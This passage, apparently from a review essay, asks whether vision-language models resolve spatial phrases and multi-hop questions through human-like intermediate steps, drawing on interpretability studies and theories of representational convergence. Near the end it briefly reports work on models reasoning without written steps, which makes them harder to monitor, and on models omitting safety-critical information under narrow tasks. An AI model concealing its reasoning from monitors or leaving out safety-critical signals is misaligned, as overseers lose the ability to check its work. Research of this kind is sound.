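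The encoder's last layer matters most. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, reversing the codes in that layer alone changed 72.5 per cent of the answers that had correctly followed a real flip, compared with 95.4 per cent when reversing them in all 32 layers. When the researchers removed the horizontal codes altogether, left–right accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, in the three models they tested. Cui, Prakash and colleagues had found that a language model can partly rebuild missing position information, but this rebuilding seems to contribute little here.

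Vertical relations, such as "below" in the card phrase, depend less consistently on the position codes. Reversing the row numbers changed only about 51 to 70 per cent of the relevant answers on the same set of questions, and 78 to 84 per cent of answers for "on" and "under" in What'sUp. Other cues may help, since a cup on a table looks different from one under it, even without a code for height.

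### From judging a relation to finding a target

In most of these experiments, the model has to say which relation holds between two named objects. Cui, Prakash and colleagues used questions closer to a referring expression, in which the model had to name the colour of the square to the left of the green one. Salazar and colleagues regard this as a recognition task and suggest that the answer may come directly from the visual tokens, not through the words. A model may therefore use the words to find the right place and then return to the picture to read what is there, as it does with a pointer.

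Models have mixed success at relating a target to a landmark in photographs. *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Tumu, Shinde and Kordjamshidi, 2025) tested whether models could draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. Qwen2.5-VL succeeded on 70.5 per cent of phrases with one relation, such as "above" or "to the left", 65.8 per cent with two chained relations, and 62.8 per cent with three. If the model resolved each relation as a separate step with a 70 per cent chance of success, two steps would succeed only about half the time. The actual decline is probably smaller because many phrases contain other clues. An object detector given only the target's name found the right object in 56 per cent of all cases.

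On balance, the models locate both objects, but as coarse position codes rather than outlines. They also represent which object is the target and which is the landmark, though errors on photographs suggest that they don't apply these roles reliably. Their answers depend on both locations in the way a comparison would require, but none of these experiments isolates the comparison step. That step could differ considerably from the human one. Yuan and colleagues favour an account in which a person gets the relation from the direction in which attention moves. A model can have both position codes available in the same layer, so it doesn't need to move from one object to the other.

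## Intermediate steps that are computed, skipped or written out

The question "Which card is below the eight of clubs?" can be answered in two steps. The first step, *f*, takes the description "the eight of clubs", *x*, and finds where that card is. The second, *g*, takes that location and finds the card below it, so the answer is *g*(*f*(*x*)). Inside-out resolution computes *f*(*x*) and passes it to *g*, while direct mapping goes from *x* to the answer without computing *f*(*x*).

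Most research on this difference uses text-only factual questions. "What is the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*?" takes two hops, from the film to Martin Scorsese and from Scorsese to 1942. Researchers call the intermediate result, here Scorsese, the bridge.

### Knowing both hops but not the answer

Models often answer two questions correctly on their own but get the question that combines them wrong. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. Each model answered at least 19 of the 20 questions correctly for either hop alone, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first wording. A typical mistake was to give the answer to the first hop, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, so the model seems to have completed only that hop.

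Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured this compositionality gap on 18 tasks, including facts, arithmetic and translation. Among the examples where a model got each hop right, they counted how often it got the combination wrong. Each prompt gave ten solved examples, such as film titles with the right years, and then an unsolved one. For Llama 3 3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20 to 100 per cent across the tasks.

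On four of the tasks, the gap shrank with model size, from 72 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 39 per cent in the 405-billion version, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. Models that write out their reasoning had smaller gaps than comparable models that don't (31 against 41 per cent for DeepSeek's models, and 18 against 49 per cent for OpenAI's). Some of the gap may arise because the model has to work out the task from the examples in the prompt. When the researchers stated the task at the start, the gap shrank faster with size.

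*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), however, found that models sometimes answer a two-hop question correctly without answering its parts correctly. A model may therefore name the card below the eight of clubs without having found the eight. In up to 18 per cent of cases, models answered both parts correctly but got the whole question wrong.

### Reading the bridge from the layers

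To see which route a model takes, Khandelwal and Pavlick examined examples that Llama 3 3B got right. At each layer, they used the logit lens to rank the bridge among all the tokens the model could produce. Their measure is the reciprocal rank, 1 divided by the rank, at the layer and token where the bridge ranks highest. A bridge scores 1 if its best rank is first, 0.25 if it is fourth, and 0.02 if it is fiftieth.

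One task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, so that "bogus" leads to "auténtico" by way of "authentic". The English opposite became readable in earlier layers than the Spanish answer. In the task of giving the birth year of a film's director, the director never became readable, even though the model gave the right year. Both tasks have the form *g*(*f*(*x*)), but only the first left a visible trace of *f*(*x*). Traces differed even between two nearly identical calculations, adding 10 and doubling, and adding 100 and doubling.

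Across all tasks, 82 per cent of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Nearly every example with opposites showed the bridge and almost none with directors did, although some tasks were mixed. The scale exaggerates this split, because scores between those limits correspond only to ranks three to ten out of more than 100,000 tokens. A director's name ranked fiftieth would count as absent, even though it would be unlikely to rank that high by chance.

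Whether a task left a trace was only weakly related to how often the model solved it (*r*² = 0.22, where *r*² is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for). Evidently, the model can skip the bridge and still solve the task.

### A shift that predicts skipping

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that the model skips the bridge when a simple route connects the question to the answer. Every token has an input vector, which the model starts from, and an output vector, which it uses to score that token as an answer. If adding the same vector to any film's input vector produced the output vector of the right year, the model could answer that way without representing the director.

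They measured how close each task comes to this ideal. From 100 examples, they fitted the one vector *t* that best leads from questions to answers, which is the average difference between the two. They then added *t* to the vectors of new questions and calculated the cosine similarity with the true answers, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here is a toy version with two numbers per vector and two examples per task:

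| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| First example | (1, 0) → (3, 1), a shift of (2, 1) | (1, 0) → (3, 1), a shift of (2, 1) |
| Second example | (0, 2) → (2, 3), a shift of (2, 1) | (0, 2) → (−2, 1), a shift of (−2, −1) |
| Average shift *t* | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Prediction for a new question at (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) |
| True answer | (3, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0 |

A model could solve task A with one addition. In task B, it has to do something different for each question, and an intermediate result may help.

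Across the 12 tasks with enough correct examples, the trace of the bridge was weaker when a single shift fitted better (*r*² = 0.65). Llama 3 8B and two models from the OLMo family gave similar values.

This correlation is strong, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the shift. A good fit may not even identify the right answer. If the output vectors for all birth years are close together, a shift that lands among them scores well for every film, and the model still has to determine the particular year some other way. The fit for the second hop alone, from director to year, predicted the traces nearly as well (*r*² = 0.51), while the fit for the first hop predicted almost nothing. So the kind of answer a task has may matter as much as whether a shortcut bypasses the bridge.

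### A missing trace is not a missing step

The logit lens can find a bridge only if the model stores it in roughly the form it would use to output it. For Scorsese, the researchers looked for the first token of his name, so a model that represented him in a form unrelated to producing "Martin" would appear to skip him. When they read the layers with a second method, which feeds a state into another prompt and has the model describe it, the correlation with the shift fell to *r*² = 0.30. Researchers can also look for the wrong step. Searching only for a carry in 36 + 59 would miss the rough estimate that Claude 3.5 Haiku used instead.

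A lens, like a probe, may find an intermediate answer that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied activity between tasks that share a first hop, such as finding an opposite. Suppose one run has to give the German for the opposite of "philosophical" and another has to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus". If the activity copied from the first run holds "practical" and the second run uses it, the second run's score for the Spanish "práctico" should rise.

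On average, the score for such an answer rose by 0.20, while the score for the original answer fell by 0.95. The score for the first run's German answer also rose, by 0.24, so the activity contained more than the bridge. For facts about products and companies, the effects were smaller, though still larger in examples with a visible bridge than in those without one. The model probably uses the bridge for opposites, but the evidence is weaker for the other tasks.

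Invented facts are a cleaner test, because no training text can have linked the question directly to the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts and then asked them two-hop questions to answer without writing out any steps. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Those successes are good evidence of an unwritten intermediate step. The failures still need an explanation, since the models had learned both facts.

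### Knowledge in the wrong layers

The second hop seems to be harder. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites work by Yang and others in which signs of the first hop grew stronger in larger models, while performance on the second hardly changed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts. The training set stated every fact individually but included two-hop questions built from only some of them. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training, but their accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued, if that fact had appeared only on its own.

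In an eight-layer model, the bridge had formed by layer 5. The trouble lay above it:

1. When the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers look up the answer, and its upper layers merely convert the answer into output.
2. In a two-hop question, the lower layers are busy finding the bridge.
3. The upper layers then have to look up the second fact, which they have learned to do only for facts that served as second hops in training.

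The researchers confirmed this by training only the upper layers on the missing facts, which substantially improved the answers. They also built a looped model that runs the same four layers twice, so the facts stored in them are available on both passes. This model succeeded on every kind of two-hop question.

VLMs face a similar problem when a question is about something in a picture. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (*Too Late to Recall*, 2025) split this into two hops, from the picture to the thing it shows and from that thing to a fact about it. For example, a model might see a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and have to say which country it is in. The researchers kept only the pictures that a VLM could identify, then compared its answers with those of the language model it was built on, which read the name instead of seeing the picture. Where no separate language model existed,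 they used the VLM's own answers when given the written name.

Eleven of 14 VLMs did worse with the picture. Some of the differences are only a few points on 1,000 questions, but those for the LLaVA models are large. The last two columns show the results when the models could write out their reasoning first:

| Model | Name, direct answer | Picture, direct answer | Name, written reasoning | Picture, written reasoning |
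|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral 12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Language models retrieve many facts about a thing in early MLPs, at the tokens that name it. In the LLaVA models, probes for the pictured object did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply only in the middle to late layers. So by the time a LLaVA model has recognised the glacier, its computation has passed the layers that could have supplied "Argentina". In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the probes did well from the start.

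To test this, Venhoff and colleagues took the early MLP outputs of a language model reading the name and copied them into the LLaVA models. On questions that only the language model had answered correctly, the LLaVA models then got 35 per cent right on average, compared with 16 per cent when the researchers copied the same outputs to random positions. Late recognition therefore explains some of the loss, but probably not all of it. Like looping, writing the name down helps because the name then enters the model at the first layer.

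A late first hop should be less of a problem for the card question, because later attention heads can still read from the visual tokens which card lies below the eight of clubs. That isn't a fact stored in early MLPs. But only so many such steps fit into one forward pass. Qwen3-VL 8B already uses layers 15 to 34 of its 36 to find a named shape and read the letter inside it, so few layers would remain if a second landmark required another round of matching after the first.

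### Nested expressions

The available evidence is about behaviour. None of the studies cited here traces a nested expression through a model from the innermost landmark to the target, so we don't know whether a VLM that correctly resolves "the five that is below the eight that is left of the king" finds the king, then the eight, then the five.

In *CoT Referring*, Dong, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to write out the inside-out order. For "the boy playing with a dog near the car", it boxes the car, then the dog, then the boy. On RefCOCOg photographs, training the model to box the landmarks as well as the target raised the overlap between its chosen region and the correct one from 70.0 to 71.2. Putting the boxes in inside-out order raised it to 73.8.

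The order probably helps because of causal masking. If the model writes the boy's box first, it can't use boxes it hasn't written yet. This makes inside-out resolution useful for a model that writes out its steps, but the researchers chose the procedure, so its success doesn't show that models adopt it unprompted.

Nor does an ordinary model seem to need it much. Dong and colleagues collected about 3,700 expressions with long chains of landmarks and scored the overlap between predicted and correct boxes:

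| Links in the chain, counting the target | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Model trained to write the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| 5 or more | 65.6 | 66.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL was not trained to write the steps in this order, yet it almost matched the other model and lost only 2.5 points on the longest chains. Either it resolves several relations internally, or it often finds the boy without them, perhaps because the photograph contains only one boy with a dog. Card displays could distinguish these explanations. If several fives lay below eights, but only one of those eights was left of the king, a model that skipped the king would often choose the wrong five.

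### Tasks that take people longer

Long chains should be hardest for models if people solve them by a series of steps that a single forward pass can't imitate. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general version of this idea. On this account, people handle a difficult picture by attending to one thing after another, which takes time but preserves accuracy, while vision-language models can proceed step by step only in text. Models should then be least accurate where people are slowest.

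They compared people with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL on three tasks:

- In the geometry task, five of six figures followed a rule, such as two lines meeting at a right angle, and the sixth broke it. The rules varied in how many geometric elements it takes to build the figure.
- In the counting task, a picture contained one to eight irregular shapes, which could overlap or stand apart and could share one colour or each have their own.
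- In the rotation task, a letter appeared next to a turned copy, which was either the same or a mirror image.

In the geometry task, the models tended to be less accurate on the rules that took people longer (*r* = −0.73 across 37 rules). The correlation was −0.88 across angles of rotation up to 90 degrees. When shapes overlapped, people counted more slowly and made slightly more mistakes, while the models' accuracy fell sharply.

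These correlations alone are weak support for the idea, because some problems are harder than others for both people and models. In the geometry task, human and model accuracy were also correlated (*r* = 0.75). Slow responses don't prove that people take separate steps either, as critics of feature integration theory have argued.

In the counting task, giving overlapping shapes different colours made the models more accurate but didn't reliably make people faster or more accurate. The prompt had asked the models to describe the picture before giving a number, so with different colours a model can list "the red shape, the blue shape" and count the items in its list. It can't do this when all the shapes are red. People can attend to a shape without having a name for it.

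### Newer models and a harder count

The four models that Budny and colleagues compared are now well behind the best ones, so their scores no longer indicate what VLMs can do. More recently, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) tested two Qwen3.5 models and two Gemma 4 models in *From Perception to Integration*. These are small open models with up to 12 billion parameters and were not the strongest of their time.

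The researchers first tested the models on four judgements separately, without written reasoning. The models correctly named the colour of a marked shape in at least 98 per cent of cases and the relation between two shapes in 90 to 100 per cent. They were less reliable at saying which side had more dots (72 to 87 per cent) and at recognising a partly hidden shape (73 to 81 per cent).

A fifth task combined these abilities. Each side of the picture held 8 to 12 partly hidden shapes in red or blue, and the model had to say which side had more red circles. Average accuracy was 58.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

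The two pictures in each pair differed only in which shapes had which colour, and this changed the correct side. The models got 58.6 per cent of individual pictures right, but they got both pictures right in only 21.0 per cent of pairs. They therefore got exactly one right in 2 × (58.6 − 21.0), or about 75 per cent, of pairs. If every answer was "left" or "right", the models chose the same side for both pictures in those pairs, so changing the colours usually did not change their answer.

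Xu and colleagues suggest that the models can make the component judgements but struggle to combine them. Errors may instead accumulate. A model that misjudges a fifth or more of partly hidden shapes has to judge 16 to 24 of them here, and with such noisy evidence it may default to one side. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A version without hidden shapes could help, because it would remove most of the noise while still requiring the model to combine its judgements.

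### Pointing, cropping and writing as substitutes for attention

Letting the models reason in writing before answering raised the share of pairs with both answers correct from 21.0 to 61.8 per cent. All four models improved on this measure. Gemma 4 12B was the only one that got worse on single pictures, and the drop was slight. In 42 per cent of its attempts, it ran out of space before it answered.

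But much of the written reasoning was unnecessary. Xu and colleagues cut the text off at several points and made the model answer from what it had written so far. Answers given before any reasoning weren't consistently accurate, but they often became correct well before the model stopped on its own. The researchers then trained a small detector to recognise this point from the model's internal state. On MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, stopping there cut the length of the reasoning by 79 per cent and raised average accuracy by about 3 points, partly because fewer attempts ended without an answer. The length of a written solution is therefore a poor guide to how many steps the model needed.

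Written reasoning works best when each object can be identified in words. In the counting task of Budny and colleagues, models trained to reason scored 99.7 per cent on separate shapes of different colours but improved little on overlapping ones. OpenAI's o3, which could crop and rotate the picture, counted separate shapes perfectly and was almost perfect on the rotation task. It did not improve on overlapping shapes, which cannot be isolated by cropping.

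Budny and colleagues treat these gains as causal evidence that the models had lacked serial processing. This is reasonable for cropping but less convincing for rotation, because the tool turns the letter upright, a step people do in their heads, and the model only has to compare two upright letters. Cards on a table are a favourable case for both methods, since each card has a name and none overlaps another. A model could write that the eight of clubs is at the upper right, crop the area below it and read the card there.

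Pointing gives a model a way to refer to objects that have no distinctive name. By swapping attention patterns between objects, Haputhanthri and colleagues examined how Molmo 7B keeps its place as it points at one object after another:

- With the pattern for an object further along, the model pointed there and carried on from that point, skipping the objects in between.
- With the pattern for an object it had already counted, it pointed there again and then resumed where it had left off.

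So the model follows an order and keeps a record of the furthest object it has reached, much like the cursor Qwen3-VL uses for lists.

They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL either to answer directly or to point at the objects first. In one task, the model had to decide whether a display of 50 coloured letters contained a target, such as a blue H. After training on displays with at most one target, both versions were nearly perfect on new displays with a single target. When the displays contained more targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version still did well. The direct version had apparently learned some regularity of displays with one target rather than how to search.

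Counting gave a similar result. After training with up to ten objects, the pointing version could count 11 to 15 objects, while the direct version's accuracy fell to zero. The comparison favors the pointing version, because its format numbers each pair of coordinates and so keeps a running count in the text. The direct version had never had to produce a number above ten.

The pointing versions learned from examples that presented the objects one by one. Their success shows that a VLM can learn a human-like procedure and apply it to larger displays, but not that a VLM would develop the procedure without such examples.

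### Harder problems without written steps

A model that writes out its steps gives us something to compare with a human procedure, and small models depend heavily on doing so. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave newly trained models three people's birth years and three statements, each matching another person's birth year to one of those three. The models then had to state one of these other people's birth years immediately, without writing out any steps. No model reliably beat guessing among the three years, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The best model was right about 50 per cent of the time, and most of its advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added some unrelated text.

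The strongest models can do considerably more without writing out intermediate steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death?" To answer this two-hop question, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop ones correctly. Anthropic's Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent. Few texts can have linked Tesla's age at death to radon, so memorised shortcuts probably don't explain most of the correct answers.

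Models have continued to solve harder problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working, including ones that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

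OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and to some changes in architecture. A better model might fit more intermediate results into its layers, or it might have learned more direct routes to the answer that need fewer of them, and neither finding shows which. The experiments with opposites and film directors found signs of both in one 3-billion-parameter model, so the answer may well differ between kinds of question. To find out, researchers would have to repeat those experiments on the strongest models.

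## Reasons to expect convergence or divergence

Researchers have traced spatial phrases only through fairly small models, so expectations about stronger ones depend partly on theory. One general argument predicts that a good enough model will take human steps:

1. The model and the person solve the same problem.
2. The problem is hard enough to leave few good solutions.
3. Training leads the model to one of them.
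4. People use one of them too.

If all four premises hold, the two solutions should be similar. The model may still not mirror the human steps, because two systems can represent the cards similarly but use those representations in a different order.

### The same problem

The person and the VLM both have to return the five below the eight of clubs on the table of seven cards, so they face the same problem at Marr's computational level. But their procedures come from the problems they faced while learning. Developers train VLMs mostly to predict text, often text about images, and a model can often produce a likely caption without working out which of two fives a speaker means. Children learn to understand speakers who want something from them, and to do so in time to respond.

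Small changes in a task can change the procedure a network learns. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) gives an example with simple networks and just four data points. Depending on how the points are arranged, the networks learn either to separate them with a flat boundary or to use a different algorithm.

Training on human language brings the problem a model solves closer to the one people solve. People wrote most of the text to describe things to each other, so it contains distinctions they find useful, such as the ranks and suits of playing cards, or the relation "below". Griffiths and colleagues point out that networks show human-like ways of combining ideas only after training on the products of symbolic systems, including language, mathematics and computer code.

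Text mostly records what people concluded, and seldom how they got there. A caption that mentions "the five below the eight" doesn't show where its writer looked first. Learning from language is therefore a better reason to expect a model to share human categories than to expect it to follow the same sequence of steps.

### Few good solutions

Cao and Yamins proposed the second premise, known as the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has. Many networks could tell a circle from a square on a plain background, but far fewer could sort photographs of everyday scenes into a thousand categories.

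If every system that solves task A also solves task B, then by definition A can't have more solutions than B. Convergence also requires A's solutions to resemble one another, which doesn't follow from their number, because a task could have exactly two solutions with nothing in common.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the stronger claim for neural networks. They distinguish two ways a layer of one network can match a layer of another. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant converts one layer's activity into the other's. In strong alignment, individual units match, apart from differences in scale.

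Their first theorem concerns two networks that align weakly in two adjacent layers. Suppose the earlier layer has *d* units, and no network of that design can solve the task with fewer than *m* units doing useful work there. Then

share of units that match ≥ *m*/*d*.

If the layer has 1,000 units and the task needs 800, at least 80 per cent of the units match. If an easier task needs only 50, the guarantee falls to 5 per cent. A second theorem covers minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two such networks align at the last layer, they also align at the earlier layers, with rare exceptions.

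It is unclear whether real networks and brains are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that large models use a good share of their units, because adding units keeps improving performance, but they have not measured this. Gandikota and colleagues found some evidence against minimality, in the form of backup routes in the largest Qwen3-VL model they tested. These routes don't strictly violate the definition of minimality, which concerns units within a layer, but they give two networks more ways to differ.

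The theorems also match the layers of one network with the layers of another, which is hard to apply to a listener. A listener who looks at the ten of clubs, then the eight, then the five uses the same visual areas for each card. Even a perfect match between those areas and a VLM's layers would not explain the order in which the listener looks at the cards.

### One function, several mechanisms

Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the possibility that different mechanisms perform the same function. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) applies the idea to models of the mind and warns that a model can seem to explain people better than it does because it behaves like them.

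There are many examples of networks learning the same task in different ways. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that language models with about a billion parameters reach the same ability through different circuits, depending on the model family. It compares this to vision, which evolved separately in vertebrates, octopuses and insects and depends on different proteins in each. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes two procedures for sorting, only one of which works on longer lists. It also cites work on counting and addition in which the outcome varied with the random numbers used to start training.

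Some of these differences may be superficial. The sorting paper cites a reply by Moisescu-Pareja and others, who argue that apparently different mechanisms for a simple task can be versions of one algorithm. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for the small part of a model's activity that a task requires, and finds that six language models share a one-dimensional core for matching verbs with singular or plural subjects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise finds circuits with different components that do the same job.

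The two sides are partly describing networks at different levels of detail. Given the card phrase, two models could use different attention heads to find the eight of clubs and then both look below it. Their circuits would differ, but they would share the human step. A model that started from the fives would differ in the step itself, and only that kind of difference counts against mirroring.

There is also direct evidence for contravariance. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and others on recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. Harder tasks made the networks' activity over time more similar across training runs, even though their weights became more different.

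If the principle is right, simple displays are a poor place to look for convergence. Finding one card among seven on a table is an easy problem with many solutions. A VLM was trained on much harder problems, which may have limited the parts it has, but it could still combine those parts in several ways to find the right card. Yamins and Nayebi recommend that neuroscientists use difficult, natural tasks for this reason. But it is much harder to tell which procedure a model used on a crowded street scene.

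### Where training leads

The third premise is close to the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. They give three reasons: more tasks leave fewer suitable representations, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks favour simple solutions.

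One test of the idea across images and text used pairs of Wikipedia images and captions. For each pair, it compared the ten images that a vision model places nearest to the image with the ten captions that a language model places nearest to the caption. The score is the share of the ten images whose captions are also in the second list, so four matches give a score of 0.4.

Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning fewer than two out of ten neighbours were shared. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak alignment or strong alignment with some noise. They also note that AI developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

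*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity tend to give larger models higher scores. Wider layers raise some scores even for unrelated data. Deeper models score higher because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is likely to be high. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects, the evidence for convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Models still tended to agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

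Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the agreement on neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 pairs, so an item's ten nearest neighbours could be quite unlike it. When the collection was expanded to 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently.

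In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that critics and defenders of convergence apply tests of different strength. They attribute at least part of the drop in measured convergence in large collections to the stricter comparison, since an item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million lie much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024. They also show that correcting for the selection of the best-matching layers can remove a trend by itself, and they regard convergence in overall structure as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the relations among items from the distances between them. According to Shi and colleagues, it finds convergence in the relations, but its measure of overall structure mostly repeats the comparison of nearest neighbours.

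*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even if networks converge, this doesn't show that they converge on a single underlying reality, because they could have learned the same accidental correlations.

For referring expressions, convergence depends mostly on the level of detail. A vision model and a language model may both group playing cards together and separate them from dogs. But a phrase that picks out one card depends on differences within the group, such as between an eight and a ten, and agreement between vision and language models is weakest at that level.

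### Similar representations, different procedures

Even full convergence of representations would not establish mirroring. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models share algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the representations also converge. Mirroring requires at least part of the algorithm to be shared. The experiments on the Platonic hypothesis measure how models arrange items, so we can't tell from them which algorithm uses the arrangement. Two VLMs could have identical maps of the seven cards, yet one could start from the eight and the other from the fives.

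In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tried to separate representation from reasoning. They gave language models 800 problems and compared the models' states using centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. They split each model's layers at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Across 14 models, similarity averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems alike but reason about them differently.

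The measurements don't fully support this conclusion. In a separate comparison, untrained networks scored 0.864 with one another and trained ones only 0.612, so a high score can come from the architecture and is weak evidence about learning. The low score in later layers is also ambiguous, because those layers prepare the output, and models with different vocabularies may prepare it differently after similar reasoning.

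Another of their results bears on contravariance. For science, common sense and common misconceptions, models were more alike on problems that most of them failed, though the difference was negligible for common sense. For mathematics, they were more alike on problems that most of them solved (0.89, compared with 0.76 on those that most failed). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so successful models must resemble one another. But they proposed this after seeing the result, and the studies of addition described earlier found quite different methods in different models.

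### Whether people use one of the few solutions

The best support for the fourth premise comes from vision. Yamins and Nayebi review evidence that the better a network performs on its task, the better a linear map from its activity predicts the responses of real neurons. Early layers best predict early visual areas, and late layers best predict late ones. Nobody trained these networks to imitate a brain, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

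However, recognising an object and resolving a phrase about two objects are different tasks. The neural evidence makes it plausible that people and VLMs detect edges, shapes and perhaps cards through similar stages, but it doesn't cover what happens once both have recognised the eight of clubs. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues that a model should match human behaviour and that its internal representations should differ from a person's no more than people's differ from one another. By that standard, how much human procedures vary also matters.

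People may also use a procedure that isn't among the best solutions. Evolution modifies what earlier generations had, so some features of brains may be accidents of that history. Others may be good solutions to a different problem, such as functioning with a human body and memory.

### Steps that come from human limits

Griffiths (2020) argued that much of what is distinctive about human intelligence comes from limits on time, computation and communication. If human cognitive steps are ways of coping with those limits, a system without the limits doesn't need the same steps, and its computation may diverge from human cognition.

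One restriction is that speech fades. Christiansen and Chater argued in 2016 that listeners face a "now-or-never bottleneck": they lose the sound of speech so quickly that they have to compress each stretch into a more lasting form before the next one replaces it. This would explain why listeners narrow down the cards as the words arrive. A transformer keeps the states of "five" and "hearts" available to every later token, so it can use them all at "clubs" without having narrowed down the cards earlier.

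But people also interpret written sentences early, even though print doesn't fade, so the bottleneck can't be the whole explanation. Readers may carry over a habit from listening, or early interpretation may have other benefits, such as letting people respond quickly.

People also see sharply in only about two degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. A listener usually has to look at a card to read its rank, so she takes in the cards one after another. A VLM's encoder gives every patch the same resolution. But people shift attention between objects even when their eyes stay still, as in the experiments with coloured diamonds, so poor peripheral vision can't account for all of their serial processing.

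People also have reason to rule out pairs as the words arrive because they can hold only a few items in mind at once. Seven cards form 42 ordered pairs of possible target and landmark, and a person who spent a quarter of a second on each would need more than ten seconds. An attention layer, however, can in principle compare all 42 pairs at the same time.

A model can do more in parallel than a person can, but the fixed number of layers in a single forward pass allows it fewer sequential steps. We should therefore expect models to replace sequences of steps with parallel comparisons where they can. For example, a VLM might test every pair of cards against the whole phrase at once, reaching the same answer as incremental narrowing without forming the successive candidate sets.

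Two considerations weaken this argument. First, training itself favors interpreting phrases early. Suppose a model learns to predict a picture's caption after seeing the picture. At "the five of hearts that is below the", it can predict the next word better if it has worked out which cards lie above a five. Those are the ten and the eight of clubs, the same two cards that listeners look at. This effect is weaker when developers train a model to answer questions, because they often score only its predictions of the answer.

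The second is that similar behaviour can arise without the same restriction. People concentrating on a task may fail to notice something obvious, such as a person in a gorilla suit. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models that omit otherwise reportable safety critical signals* (2026) describes a counterpart in AI models, which leave out important information when given a narrow task but report it when given open instructions. The paper attributes this to the task's effect on what models report, not to limited capacity. A model that ignores the left-hand five may therefore look like a person with limited attention, but for a different reason.

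### Compositional behaviour and compositional mechanisms

An older debate is about whether one can infer a system's mechanism from how it combines ideas. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought is systematic, meaning, for example, that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this ability by design, because it builds both sentences from the same parts with the same rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the neural networks of their time lacked it and were therefore poor models of the mind.

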